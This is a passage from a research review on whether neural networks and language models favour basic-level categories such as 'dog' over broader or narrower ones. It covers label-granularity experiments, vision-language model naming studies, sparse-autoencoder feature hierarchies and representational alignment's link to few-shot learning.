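If basic labels work well because they are at the basic level, broader labels should work less well. Ahn and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 30 basic categories, such as "banana" and "van", grouped into ten superordinate ones, such as "fruit" and "vehicle". They trained small networks on basic labels only, on superordinate labels only, or on one kind and then the other, in either order. They then tested the networks on new pictures of the same 30 categories.

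The network that learned superordinate labels first and basic labels second was generally the most robust to added noise or blur. It was often no better than the others at handling changes in brightness, position or angle. Its accuracy still fell by about half under the distortions, including ones that people hardly notice.

It also relied more on shape. Ahn and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Of the pictures that a network classified by either shape or texture, they counted the share it classified by shape. At the basic level, this share was 59% for this network and 55% for the one trained in the reverse order. The two networks trained on a single level relied more on texture.

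The results on human-likeness were less decisive. The superordinate-then-basic network correlated best with brain scans (0.54 on average, compared with 0.50 for basic labels only), but the scans came from three people and the difference was not significant. Networks and people also picked the odd one out of three things. When two came from one superordinate category and the third from another, such as a lemon, an orange and a minivan, networks that had learned superordinate labels agreed with people about 90% of the time, compared with 87% for basic labels only. When all three came from one superordinate category, such as a lemon, an orange and a banana, both networks trained on two levels scored 62% and the basic-only network 56%, but there were only ten such triplets and the difference was not significant.

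A network trained only on superordinate labels such as "fruit" still distinguished basic-level categories such as bananas and lemons. A linear probe on that network identified the 30 basic categories with 80% accuracy, compared with 87% for the network trained on basic-level labels.

As a control, Ahn and colleagues then trained a network on nonsense superordinates, one of which might combine flutes, lemons and lions, before training it on the basic labels. This network was at times as robust as the one that had learned real superordinates, which complicates any explanation based on meaning. They concluded that coarse labels help in general and that the benefits reported for basic labels are not specific to that level. Extra training could also explain some of the benefit, since the networks trained in two stages probably had more training than the others, and Wang and Cottrell gained a point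 from extra training.

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), Mehta and Bonner varied the number of classes much more systematically. They trained hundreds of networks on the same ImageNet pictures with between 2 and 64 classes, and compared them with networks trained on the usual 1,000. Within each type of network, only the labels and the size of the output layer changed.

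Researchers made coarse classes by taking an existing network's representations of all the pictures and finding the direction in which these varied most. Splitting the pictures at the median along that direction gives two classes, a second split along the next direction gives four, and a third gives eight. When the existing network is CLIP, which was trained on captions, the first split mostly separates natural from artificial things. A new network then learns these classes from scratch.

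Networks trained on only eight such classes matched human similarity judgements for the THINGS objects better than networks trained on 1,000 classes, and the advantage held for 82% of the individual objects. An eight-class network also beat every pretrained network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, which were trained on far more pictures. Networks trained with coarse labels on just 10,000 pictures still did better than networks trained with 1,000 classes on the full set.

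CLIP learned from captions, so labels derived from it could pass on human categories. Mehta and Bonner therefore also used classes derived from DINOv3, which learns from pictures without labels. Networks trained on eight or more of these classes again matched people better than networks trained on 1,000 classes. This suggests that the coarse divisions need not come from human names. But not every coarse division works. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixel values, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, matched brain recordings poorly.

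If the basic level were best, networks' match with people should peak there and fall off on both sides. None of these studies tests this fairly, because none measured the match above, at and below that level. Mehta and Bonner went from 64 classes to 1,000, skipping the range of a few hundred classes where basic categories lie. Ahn and colleagues used no labels below the basic level, and Peterson and colleagues used none above it.

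One result suggests that broader classes may not always be better. When Mehta and Bonner took their classes from the WordNet hierarchy, training on two, three or four classes did not beat training on 1,000, but training on ten did. The match kept improving up to 57 classes, the largest number they tried, so the best number could be higher.

The choice of human data also favours broad labels. THINGS consists mostly of comparisons between different kinds of object, and Mehta and Bonner averaged all the pictures of each kind, so distinguishing poodles from terriers doesn't improve a network's match to the human data. They acknowledge that people's finer distinctions require learning beyond a handful of broad classes. The experiments suggest that ImageNet's labels are too fine to produce human-like similarities and that many coarser sets are better, but they don't single out the level of "dog"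 as the best.

### The Ecoset comparison

Ecoset is an image collection with 565 basic-level categories, chosen to resemble what people encounter in everyday life. If basic labels make networks more human-like, networks trained on Ecoset should match people better than networks trained on ImageNet. Brain scans support this prediction. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) used Ecoset for training because earlier work had found that networks trained on it better predict activity in people's higher visual cortex.

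Muttenthaler and colleagues report the opposite for similarity judgements. They tested four types of network on the Levels triplets and concluded that the Ecoset versions match people worse in most settings. Their figures don't really support that summary:

| Network | Coarse: Ecoset | Coarse: ImageNet | Fine: Ecoset | Fine: ImageNet | Boundary: Ecoset | Boundary: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
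| AlexNet | **42.8%** | 38.4% | **44.4%** | 44.3% | **55.5%** | 49.8% |
| VGG-16 | **42.7%** | 40.2% | 45.2% | **50.0%** | 60.3% | **64.6%** |
| ResNet-50 | 45.0% | **46.5%** | 44.8% | **50.0%** | 63.9% | **91.9%** |
| Inception v3 | **45.9%** | 36.1% | **49.6%** | 35.8% | 70.4% | **82.3%** |

Networks trained on ecoset do better than their ImageNet versions in six of the 12 comparisons, including three of the four for coarse triplets. Averaged over the four networks, the ecoset versions are ahead by about 4 points on coarse triplets and 1 point on fine ones, but behind by about 10 on boundary triplets. The lead on fine triplets is entirely due to Inception v3, whose ImageNet version again did unusually badly.

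The boundary triplets favour ImageNet networks, because the two matching pictures always come from the same ImageNet class. An ImageNet network has learned to sort pictures into these classes, while an Ecoset network's training may never have required it to separate them. On the coarse triplets, where this advantage should matter less, networks trained on basic labels mostly do better.

However, Muttenthaler and colleagues cite their earlier finding that networks trained on Ecoset did worse than those trained on ImageNet on three other sets of human similarity judgements. They think the likely reason is that ImageNet has more classes. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2026 results, in which networks trained on the same pictures but with far fewer classes matched people better.

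Ecoset and ImageNet differ in their photographs as well as their labels, so comparing networks trained on them can't isolate the effect of the labels. *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024) mapped which parts of a picture mattered most for matching human judgements. The maps often differed between a VGG-16 trained on Ecoset and one trained on ImageNet, and the study suggests that either network may be the more plausible model of people, depending on the category of object.

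### Finer labels and accuracy on new pictures

The experiments with coarse labels mostly measure resemblance to people, but in research on accuracy, finer labels often give better results. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, trained copies of a network on ImageNet21k, a larger version of ImageNet, using labels from a different height of the WordNet tree for each copy. They then trained each copy further on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. The finer the first set of labels, the higher the final accuracy. With about 1,000 classes in the first stage, the network was barely more accurate than one that skipped that stage, even though ImageNet21k has about ten times as many pictures as the 1,000-class dataset.

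This doesn't show that fine labels are best for recognizing basic categories, since most of the 1,000 target classes are subordinate. But a follow-up, *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024), proves for a simplified case that pretraining on fine labels can help even when the target categories are as broad as "cat" or "dog".

In this model, a picture is a set of patches. Some contain a common feature, such as the ear shape most cats share. Others contain a feature of one breed, such as a Persian's fur, and the rest are noise. A hard picture lacks the common feature and contains faint traces of the other animal, as a close-up of fur might.

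If there are ten equally frequent cat breeds, each breed's feature appears in only a tenth of the cat pictures, while the common feature appears in nearly all of them. A network trained to tell cats from dogs can get almost everything right using the common feature, and then has little error left to learn from. If the labels are breeds, each breed's feature appears throughout its class, so the network learns it too. Hong and colleagues prove that as the pictures' dimension grows, the error on easy pictures shrinks towards zero with either coarse or fine labels, but the error on hard pictures does so only with fine labels.

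The common feature here works much like a shortcut. However, the proof assumes that the training and test pictures contain the same features and that the labels are correct. It therefore covers rare pictures of familiar kinds, a milder problem than generalizing from photographs to sketches. In practice, Hong and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on a meaningful label hierarchy and a good match between the two sets of labels.

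Training on fine labels can also hurt performance on broad classes. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on either two broad classes or the narrower classes within them. For the networks trained on narrow classes, they added up the probabilities within each broad class to get a broad answer. Fine labels tended to help when a network had many parameters and few training pictures. With more pictures or smaller networks, training on the broad classes worked better because learning the extra distinctions interfered with learning the broad ones.

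Whether fine labels helped also depended on how the classes were grouped. Fine labels never helped a network separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks, a task that doesn't require the boundary between cats and dogs. They always helped when the groups were cats and trucks versus dogs and cars, which requires nearly every boundary between the four classes. Pirovano and colleagues use the term "boundary redundancy" for the share of boundaries a task doesn't require. It should be high for categories like "dog" and "animal", whose members look alike, so fine labels may add little there. However, the networks had a few dozen hidden units, and the researchers leave large modern models to future work.

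In these experiments, networks trained with coarser labels match human similarity judgements more closely, while those trained with finer labels are often more accurate on new pictures. Different studies measured the two effects, so nobody has shown a trade-off between them. A closer match with human judgements isn't by itself evidence of better generalization, though the case for human-like concepts tends to link the two.

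### Labels that name several levels

In the experiments of Wang and Cottrell and of Ahn and colleagues, the networks that did best had learned labels at two levels. Other researchers give a network the whole hierarchy at once. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) measures how far apart two classes are in the WordNet tree and adds a term to the training penalty that encourages the network to give some probability to classes near the correct one. For a Dalmatian, the penalty is then smaller if the network favors "poodle" over "truck". The paper argues that this makes networks rely less on spurious cues. It also applies the method to hierarchies made by clustering a network's own representations, so people don't have to supply the tree.

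Biology provides a ready-made hierarchy of labels. *BioCLIP* (2023) trained the CLIP network further on about ten million pictures of organisms, each paired with its scientific classification as text. Two species in the same genus share most of their label, so the network tends to learn similar representations for their pictures, even without a separate label marking the species as related. This should help with species the network has never seen, since a new species still belongs to a familiar genus or family. In BioCLIP's tests, this training generalized significantly better than ordinary hierarchical classification.

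In its successor, *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish species and found that it arranged Darwin's finches by beak size, which was not in the labels. The network also preserved differences within a species, in directions of its representation at right angles to those that separate species. The two kinds of difference became more cleanly separated as the researchers scaled up training. Labels at one level can therefore determine which differences most affect how similar a network's representations are, without removing finer differences.

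## Category levels in what recent models say and in their internal features

A classifier trained on dog breeds can't answer "dog", so its answers can't show which level it would use if it had the option. A vision-language model writes text about a picture, so it can answer "animal", "dog" or "Dalmatian". Researchers can therefore give it a test close to the free-naming test of 1976, except that the model's answers also reflect the vast amount of human writing it was trained on.

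### What models call things

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, ran such a test on two small open models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo. They took 28,250 pictures, 50 from each of Ecoset's 565 categories, and told the models to describe the main subject "in minimal words". They counted an answer as basic if it contained the category's name, such as "An airplane on a runway" for the airplane category. They then repeated the test with a prompt that made the model name a type of expert on the object and claim to be one.

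| Prompt and pictures | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, all pictures | 60% | 52% |
| Plain prompt, biological categories | 64% | 55% |
| Plain prompt, other categories | 58% | 51% |
| Expert prompt, all pictures | 54% | 49% |
| Expert prompt, biological categories | 61% | 49.4% |
| Expert prompt, other categories | 51% | 49.1% |

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that both models prefer the basic level and that, like human experts, they use it less in an expert role.

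This is hard to accept as it stands because the scoring only checks whether an answer contains the category word. When the category is "airplane", "jet" gets no credit, but "passenger airplane", a subordinate name, gets full credit. "A dog on a couch" would count as a basic-level answer for "couch". Answers that lacked the word could also be mistakes, or correct descriptions of a mislabelled picture (one "banana" picture shows a child in front of what seems to be a banana tree). Sawyer and colleagues describe all answers without the word as subordinate or superordinate, but they didn't sort them, so we don't know how often either model chose a broader or narrower name.

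They also set the human standard at 50%, reasoning that people use the basic category most often and so should use it at least half the time. But with three levels to choose from, the most common one could have a share of only 40%. And if Rosch's students are the standard, 50% is far too low, since they almost always used basic names.

That comparison would be unfair to the models, because names vary more for everyday photographs. *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023) points out that "baby", "human" and "person" can all be valid names for the same baby, and describes ManyNames, a dataset of the names that many people gave each object. Llama and Molmo should be compared with people's answers to the same pictures and prompt, scored by the same program, but Sawyer and colleagues have no such answers.

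The drop under the expert prompt is too large to be chance, although the published test statistics are inflated. (For Llama, the counts give a z-value of about 14, but the paper reports 77.) Molmo's gap of 0.3 points between biological and other categories under that prompt, which the paper calls significant, is well within chance. The reason the scores dropped is less clear. The models could write at most 30 tokens, or pieces of words, and under the expert prompt they used some of these to state a job title. In one example, the model introduced itself twice as a "Marinier" before describing "a black anchor with a yellow rope". The limit may have cut off other answers before they reached the noun. That example still uses the basic word, and there is no evidence that the lost answers were more specific, as the answers of Tanaka and Taylor's dog and bird experts were.

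Even with perfect scoring, the test could not show whether a model has a preferred level of concepts or only copies how people use words. Ecoset's creators chose its category names partly by how often people use the words. A model could therefore do well by writing the most common word that fits the picture. Rosch and colleagues could rule this out for their students, who avoided superordinate words even when those were more frequent. Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that choosing categories by word frequency may have affected the results.

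Other work suggests that much of a model's naming comes from language. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues gave language models the names of several subordinate kinds and asked for their category. The models recovered basic-level names better than superordinate ones. The researchers suspect this is because subordinate and basic words occur together more often in text. The subordinate name often contains the basic one, as "grizzly bear" contains "bear".

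The same models were less reliable at going from a basic category to its kinds. Pedrotti and colleagues collected 24,659 answers from 365 Italian speakers who listed kinds of 187 basic things, such as dogs and pasta, and gave the models the same task. A large collection of Italian web pages contained 82% of the kinds that the best model listed and 53% of those that the weakest listed. The best model tended to extend word patterns, going from the real "red fir" and "Douglas fir" to a "red California fir" that doesn't exist. Both people and models did best on foods and worst on plants.

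*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models converge on 21 common colour terms, a finer vocabulary than the 11 basic terms found in studies of people. The choice of language model also affected the colour names, independently of how the system processed images. Together, these results make copied usage the more likely explanation of the Ecoset scores. The two models often name things at the basic level, but their internal similarities needn't follow the same pattern.

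### Compression and the boundaries of categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, examined those internal similarities in more than 40 language models. They start from a trade-off much like Rosch's, between having few categories and having categories whose members are alike. The score for a grouping adds up the two costs, so lower is better:

score = I + β × D

I is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. If N items fall into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, then

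I = log₂ N − (1/N) × Σ n_c log₂ n_c

D is the spread, which is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the average of its group. The number β sets how much spread matters compared with bits.

The miniature world of dogs, cats, cars and trucks shows how this works. Write each item as a list of 17 zeros and ones, one for each feature in that world. With β = 1, the scores are:

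| Grouping | Bits (I) | Spread (D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 0 | 2.625 | 2.625 |
| Animals, vehicles | 1 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Dogs, cats, cars, trucks | 2 | 0.5 | **2.5** |
| Eight single items | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The middle level scores best, as it did with category utility. The two scores are related, since the fall in spread from the first row to any other is exactly half of the total gain in category utility for that level. They differ only in how they penalize narrow categories. The size of the penalty again determines which level scores best. If β is below 0.94, the best grouping puts all items in one category, and if β is above 2, it puts each item in its own category.

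Shani and colleagues didn't use the score to look for a basic level. Their human data come from three 1970s studies and cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. Most of these categories are superordinate by Rosch's classification. The researchers grouped each model's representations into as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured how well the clusters matched those categories on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match).

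All the models did better than chance. Their scores averaged about 0.45 for fixed word vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Size mattered little, as BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Unlike today's chatbots, which are decoders that learn to predict the next word, BERT is an encoder that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, came close to the best layers of modern models.

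They also followed one decoder, OLMo, through 57 stages of training. Its agreement with the human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, and only slowly after that. This fits the idea that networks learn broad distinctions early, but the study had no narrower categories to compare.

The models did much worse at typicality, which is how good an example an item is of its category. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance. Shani and colleagues correlated human typicality ratings with the similarity between a model's vectors for an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird". The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most decoders. The layers that separated categories best were worse at typicality than the fixed word vectors. So a model can group birds together roughly as people do but differ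 from people on which birds are most typical.

Comparing single vectors may underestimate how much information about typicality the models hold. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT gave typicality ratings comparable to people's when asked, with figures of 0.60 to 0.64. Such a model must contain this information, even if the distance between two word vectors doesn't capture it.

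The boldest claim in *From Tokens to Thoughts* is that language models compress more efficiently than people, who keep "inefficient" categories because these are more useful. The evidence is that the models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. But k-means, the method that produced the clusters, minimizes spread, which is half of the score. The human categories were apparently also scored in the model's own space, because the 1970s studies provide ratings but no vectors. Any grouping made for other reasons would probably score worse on this measure. The finding that models match human category boundaries better than human typicality ratings doesn't depend on this comparison and is more convincing.

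### What makes a model's similarities human-like

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to find out which design choices make a model's representations more human-like. They asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about which of two objects is more similar to a third, using 128 objects from THINGS such as "lion", "banjo" and "car". From the answers they computed a 30-dimensional map of the objects and compared it with a map based on people's odd-one-out choices.

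Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a human-like map. It pulled members of the same category together and pushed different categories apart. Wider layers also helped. Training on images as well as text made no difference in a simple comparison, but it predicted a slightly worse match once the researchers controlled for other differences between the models. More capable models did not always match people better. GPT-5.4 did less well than some open models with much lower scores on a hard reasoning test, while FastText, another method with one fixed vector per word, did notably well.

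The maps are built from the models' answers, so instruction tuning may have improved them partly by making the models better at answering the question. The study also doesn't compare category levels, because its objects are all about equally general. It can show whether a model puts lions nearer to other animals than to banjos, but not whether the model treats "lion" as a more natural unit than "animal".

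Vision models have been no better at typicality, even for basic-level categories. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, used judgments from about 30 people per category, who saw five pictures, say of chairs, and picked the most and least typical. Inbar and Golan tried to predict these choices for 785 categories from the representations of five vision networks. With each network, they tested three theories of what a category is: an average example, a collection of remembered examples, or a region on one side of a boundary.

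The best combination, which used average examples and a network trained on ImageNet labels, predicted both picks correctly 15.3% of the time, though it wasn't significantly better than all the others. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, and the other participants' choices predicted a person's picks 32.75% of the time. The boundary theory was clearly the best at putting pictures in the right category, but not clearly the best at predicting typicality, so we can infer little from a network's ability to recognize chairs about which chairs it treats as typical.

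### How one representation can hold "dog" and "corgi"

All of these studies compare whole representations, but a representation could also contain separate parts for separate levels. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on a finding of this kind by Kiho Park, Victor Veitch and colleagues. In the language models Park's group studied, the vector for "corgi" is the sum of a vector for "dog" and a second vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, so a representation that contains "corgi" always contains "dog". The second vectors for all the breeds lie in a small subspace, at the corners of a shape with one corner per breed.

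This arrangement is compatible with any basic level. Suppose "corgi" has three parts at right angles to one another: one for being an animal, one for being a dog among animals and one for being a corgi among dogs. The lengths of the parts determine the cosine similarities:

| Lengths (animal, dog, corgi) | Corgi and greyhound | Corgi and tabby cat | Corgi and truck | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
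| 1, 2, 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | at the edge of "dog" |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0 | at the edge of "animal" |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | at the edge of "corgi" |

A network with a human-like basic level would need a long middle part, but finding that the parts add up doesn't establish how long each one is.

### Sparse autoencoders, splitting and absorption

To find the parts of a representation without deciding in advance what they are, researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's representation as a weighted sum of vectors from a large dictionary. In the simplest version, training minimizes

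squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the weights)

The first term keeps the rewritten version accurate. The second penalizes using many dictionary vectors at once, so most weights are zero for any one picture or word. Each dictionary vector is called a feature, and a feature "fires" when its weight is above zero. If the pictures that make a feature fire most strongly all show dogs, researchers call it a "dog" feature.

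Features can influence what a model writes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, which the chatbot LLaVA uses to process images. They showed LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem. As they turned up one "pencil" feature, the poem became more and more about pencils.

Checking whether such a dictionary has a feature for "animal", "dog" or "corgi" is an unreliable way to find category levels, because the penalty on weights distorts hierarchies. Suppose the network represents a corgi as a "dog" part of length 2 plus a "corgi" part of length 1 at right angles to it, leaving "animal" aside. Dictionary vectors all have length 1, so using one feature for each part takes a total weight of 2 + 1 = 3. A single feature that points along the sum reconstructs the corgi just as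 well with a weight of only √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24. Training therefore favours a "corgi" feature that represents both parts, while the "dog" feature fires for greyhounds but not for corgis. This is called feature absorption. Anyone who used the "dog" feature to find dogs would miss the corgis, even though the network represents them as dogs.

Feature splitting can go further and remove the general "dog" feature altogether, because a larger dictionary has room for a feature for every breed. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a real example, in which a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into separate features for its digits, letters and other characters.

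Dorrell proves that splitting follows from the method. The best dictionary of a given size never contains a feature that fires only when another feature is firing. It therefore can't contain both a "dog" feature and a "corgi" feature, because the "corgi" feature would fire only when the "dog" feature did. This makes a missing "dog" feature poor evidence that the network has no concept of dogs. Dorrell also shows that wider dictionaries keep refining their categories until, in the limit, every distinct direction in the data has its own feature. That limit is far beyond any practical size, but *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that splitting already gets worse as ordinary dictionaries grow.

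### Looking for hierarchies among features

Some features cover whole natural groups. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 12,288 features on each layer of the self-supervised network DINOv2. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that made it fire, found the smallest WordNet group containing them all, and calculated how much of that group the feature covered. One feature in layer 24 fired for seven kinds of bird, about 12% of its group. Ninety features in layer 36 fired for more than one class and covered their group completely. These fully covered groups include whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

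This is further evidence that categories broader than ImageNet's classes can emerge without labels. But full coverage is a biased guide to the preferred level, because small groups are easier to cover fully. The "whale" feature needed to fire only for orcas and grey whales, while a "dog" feature would have to fire for well over a hundred breeds and nothing else.

Pach and colleagues compared features with the biological classification of the species in iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. They used a Matryoshka autoencoder, which reconstructs each representation several times, first with a few features and then with increasingly large sets, which pushes the first features to be general. They took the set sizes (3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features) from the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. For each feature, they took the 16 pictures that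 activated it most strongly and found the smallest biological group that each pair of pictures shared.

| Features added at this step | Rank that suggested the size | Average depth of the shared group |
|---|---|---|
| First | Kingdom | 3.33 |
| Second | Phylum | 2.92 |
| Third | Class | 3.85 |
| Fourth | Order | 3.86 |
| Fifth | Family | 4.06 |

A depth of 3 means the pictures share a class, such as birds, and a depth of 4 means they share an order, such as owls. Pach and colleagues conclude that the features' hierarchy can match the human one. The later features are somewhat narrower, but the first two steps are in the wrong order, and the three features meant to be as broad as kingdoms are narrower than classes.

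Nearly all the averages lie between "bird" and "owl", but this doesn't show that the features have a basic level there. An average of 3.9 could come from a mixture of very broad and very narrow features. Judging a feature by its 16 strongest pictures can also make it look narrower than it is, for example if a general "animal" feature happens to fire most strongly for owls.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, ran a more thorough test of six kinds of sparse autoencoder. They built a hierarchy for most of them from how features fire together. If "tennis" nearly always fires when "tennis racket" does, then "tennis" becomes the parent. They used 500,000 pictures to build the hierarchies and another 500,000 to evaluate them. The results for CLIP were:

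| Kind of autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2,120 | 80 |
| Grouped features (EWG) | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested numbers of active features | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Built-in hierarchy (H-SAE) | 6,137 | 0 |

The sixth kind produced no hierarchy. Even the plain autoencoder had sensible families of features, with parents mostly broader than their children and siblings similar to each other, but the parents fired unreliably. Besides ordinary absorption, Grandien and colleagues found a "soft" form, in which parent and child both fire, but the parent fires more weakly when the child fires more strongly. For example, a "dog" feature would fire weakly when a "corgi" feature fires strongly.

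In Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE, a child feature such as "corgi" can fire only if its parent, "dog", does. When they tested it on the language model Gemma 2, it reduced absorption and learned sensible hierarchies, such as an "airports" feature with "US airport" beneath it. On pictures, however, Grandien and colleagues found that the children were often more general than their parents or had no clear meaning, so forcing features into a hierarchy evidently doesn't ensure that the hierarchy is meaningful.

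Results were similar for CLIP, DINOv2 and the image representations of Gemma 4, which suggests that the main obstacle is how researchers train sparse autoencoders. The network still partly determines which families appear. In CLIP, the "birds" feature included angels. A "pool" feature had both swimming pools and billiard tables beneath it, presumably because CLIP learned from captions and English uses one word for both.

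### Whether any level stands out

In Grandien and colleagues' deepest hierarchy, features at the second level were clearly more specific than those at the top, but specificity changed little below that. This resembles Rosch's 1976 finding that attribute counts rose steeply at first and then levelled off. But the levels of this hierarchy have no fixed relation to the human ones. For example, "birds" and "pool" are both at the top, while "chickens" is on the second level, with roosters, hens and eggs below it.

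Dictionary size has a much clearer effect. Pach and colleagues scored each feature by how similar the pictures that make it fire are to one another, a measure that agreed with people's judgements 79% of the time. For plain features in CLIP's last layer, the highest score rose from 0.57 in a dictionary as wide as the layer to 1.00 in one 64 times wider. The average score rose from 0.12 to 0.19 and then fell to 0.13, so the widest dictionary contained many unfocused features alongside the extremely narrow ones. Features in a single dictionary therefore vary in how specific they are, but the narrowest categories a researcher finds depend largely on how many features the dictionary has and how many may fire at once.

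On present evidence, no category level stands out among features, and finding a "dog" feature in one dictionary is not evidence that "dog" is a more natural unit for the network than "animal" or "corgi". Comparing dictionaries of different sizes might provide that evidence. If "dog" is the more natural unit, a single feature that fires for nearly all dogs and little else should appear across a wider range of dictionary sizes than the equivalent feature for "animal" or "corgi". None of these studies makes this comparison, although the 308 basic categories that Wang and Cottrell compiled for ImageNet could be a starting point.

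## The case that human-like representations generalize better

People choose the tasks that networks perform, write the labels and decide which answers are right. A network that represents things as similar when people see them as similar should therefore need fewer examples to learn what a label covers. Someone who labels a Dalmatian "dog" expects the label to cover poodles too, and a network that already places Dalmatians near poodles will probably extend it that way. A network that places Dalmatians near cows and pandas because of their colouring needs more examples to learn that coat pattern doesn't matter.

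Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, turned this intuition into a mathematical prediction and tested it on 491 image networks. They predicted that networks whose similarities between images closely match people's learn well from a few examples. More surprisingly, they predicted the same for networks whose similarities are very unlike people's, and that networks in between do worst.

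### Teaching through a noisy channel

In a thought experiment, a teacher, Alice, and a student, Bob, know the same n objects, but each has their own sense of which ones are alike. Alice sees a new object and wants Bob to learn where it belongs among the old ones. She can only answer questions such as "is it closer to the cat or to the truck?", and each answer lets Bob rule out part of the space in which he represents the objects. If they agree on every similarity, Bob needs at least on the order of d × log n answers, where d is the number of dimensions in that space.

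If they disagree, some of Alice's answers mislead him. She might truthfully answer that a wolf is closer to a dog than to a fox when the opposite holds in Bob's space. Let ε be the share of such triplets on which the two differ, so their representational alignment is 1 − ε. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat this as a standard problem in information theory, in which a noisy channel carries yes-or-no answers and flips each one with probability ε. The useful information per answer, called the channel's capacity, is

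C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

and Bob needs at least 1/C times as many answers as he would without noise. If 100 answers would do with perfect agreement, the formula gives:

| Triplets on which Alice and Bob agree | Capacity (bits per answer) | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 188 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 530 |
| 60% | 0.03 | about 3,440 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
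| 25% | 0.19 | 530 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 188 |

At 50% agreement, Alice's answers are no better than coin tosses. Below that they become useful again, because a student who knows that 90% of the answers are wrong can reverse them all. The speed of learning therefore forms a U when plotted against agreement. The result extends to ordinary classification because class labels can be translated into triplets, so a student who needs fewer answers also needs fewer labelled examples.

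In the model, disagreements are scattered at random, which is unlikely for real networks. A network might arrange animals exactly as people do and jumble all the tools. Its overall agreement with people would be moderate, but it could still learn a new animal quickly.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths also predict the same U-shaped relationship when the data shifts, provided the shift doesn't affect the teacher. For adversarial examples, which they define as the objects on which teacher and student disagree most, they predict that more representational alignment is always better.

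### The test on 491 networks

To measure representational alignment, Sucholutsky and Griffiths used more than 425,000 similarity judgements by 1,200 people on six sets of pictures. They scored each network by its agreement with people on triplets, by the rank correlation of its similarities with people's, and by the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which also takes account of how large the similarities are. To test few-shot learning, they gave simple classifiers between 1 and 80 examples of each class in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They used ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch for unfamiliar inputs. By the Pearson score, groups of five networks had these average accuracies:

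| Test | Five most aligned with people | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The order is the same when the triplet score picks the groups, but the gaps are smaller (44.6%, 18.4% and 30.0% on ImageNet-A).

These gaps are large, but they come from only 15 of the 491 networks and are not corrected for each network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths used all the networks and corrected for ImageNet accuracy, the relationship was much weaker. They correlated accuracy on the three tests with the squared distance of each network's score from the average, so a positive correlation means that networks far from the average in either direction do better. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.24, or 2–6% of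 the variance. ImageNet accuracy correlated with accuracy on the same tests at 0.81 to 0.86.

The results for few-shot learning were stronger. Representational alignment predicted about 20% of the variance when the classifiers had one example of each CIFAR-100 class. The effect was smaller for pictures of clothing and smaller still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged.

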